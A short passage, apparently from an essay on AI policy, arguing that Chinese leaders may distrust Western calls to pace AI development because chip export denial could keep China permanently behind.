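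Chinese leaders have their own reason to distrust the calls for pacing. A plan that preserves America's lead and denies chips to China could look to them like a way to keep their country permanently in second place.
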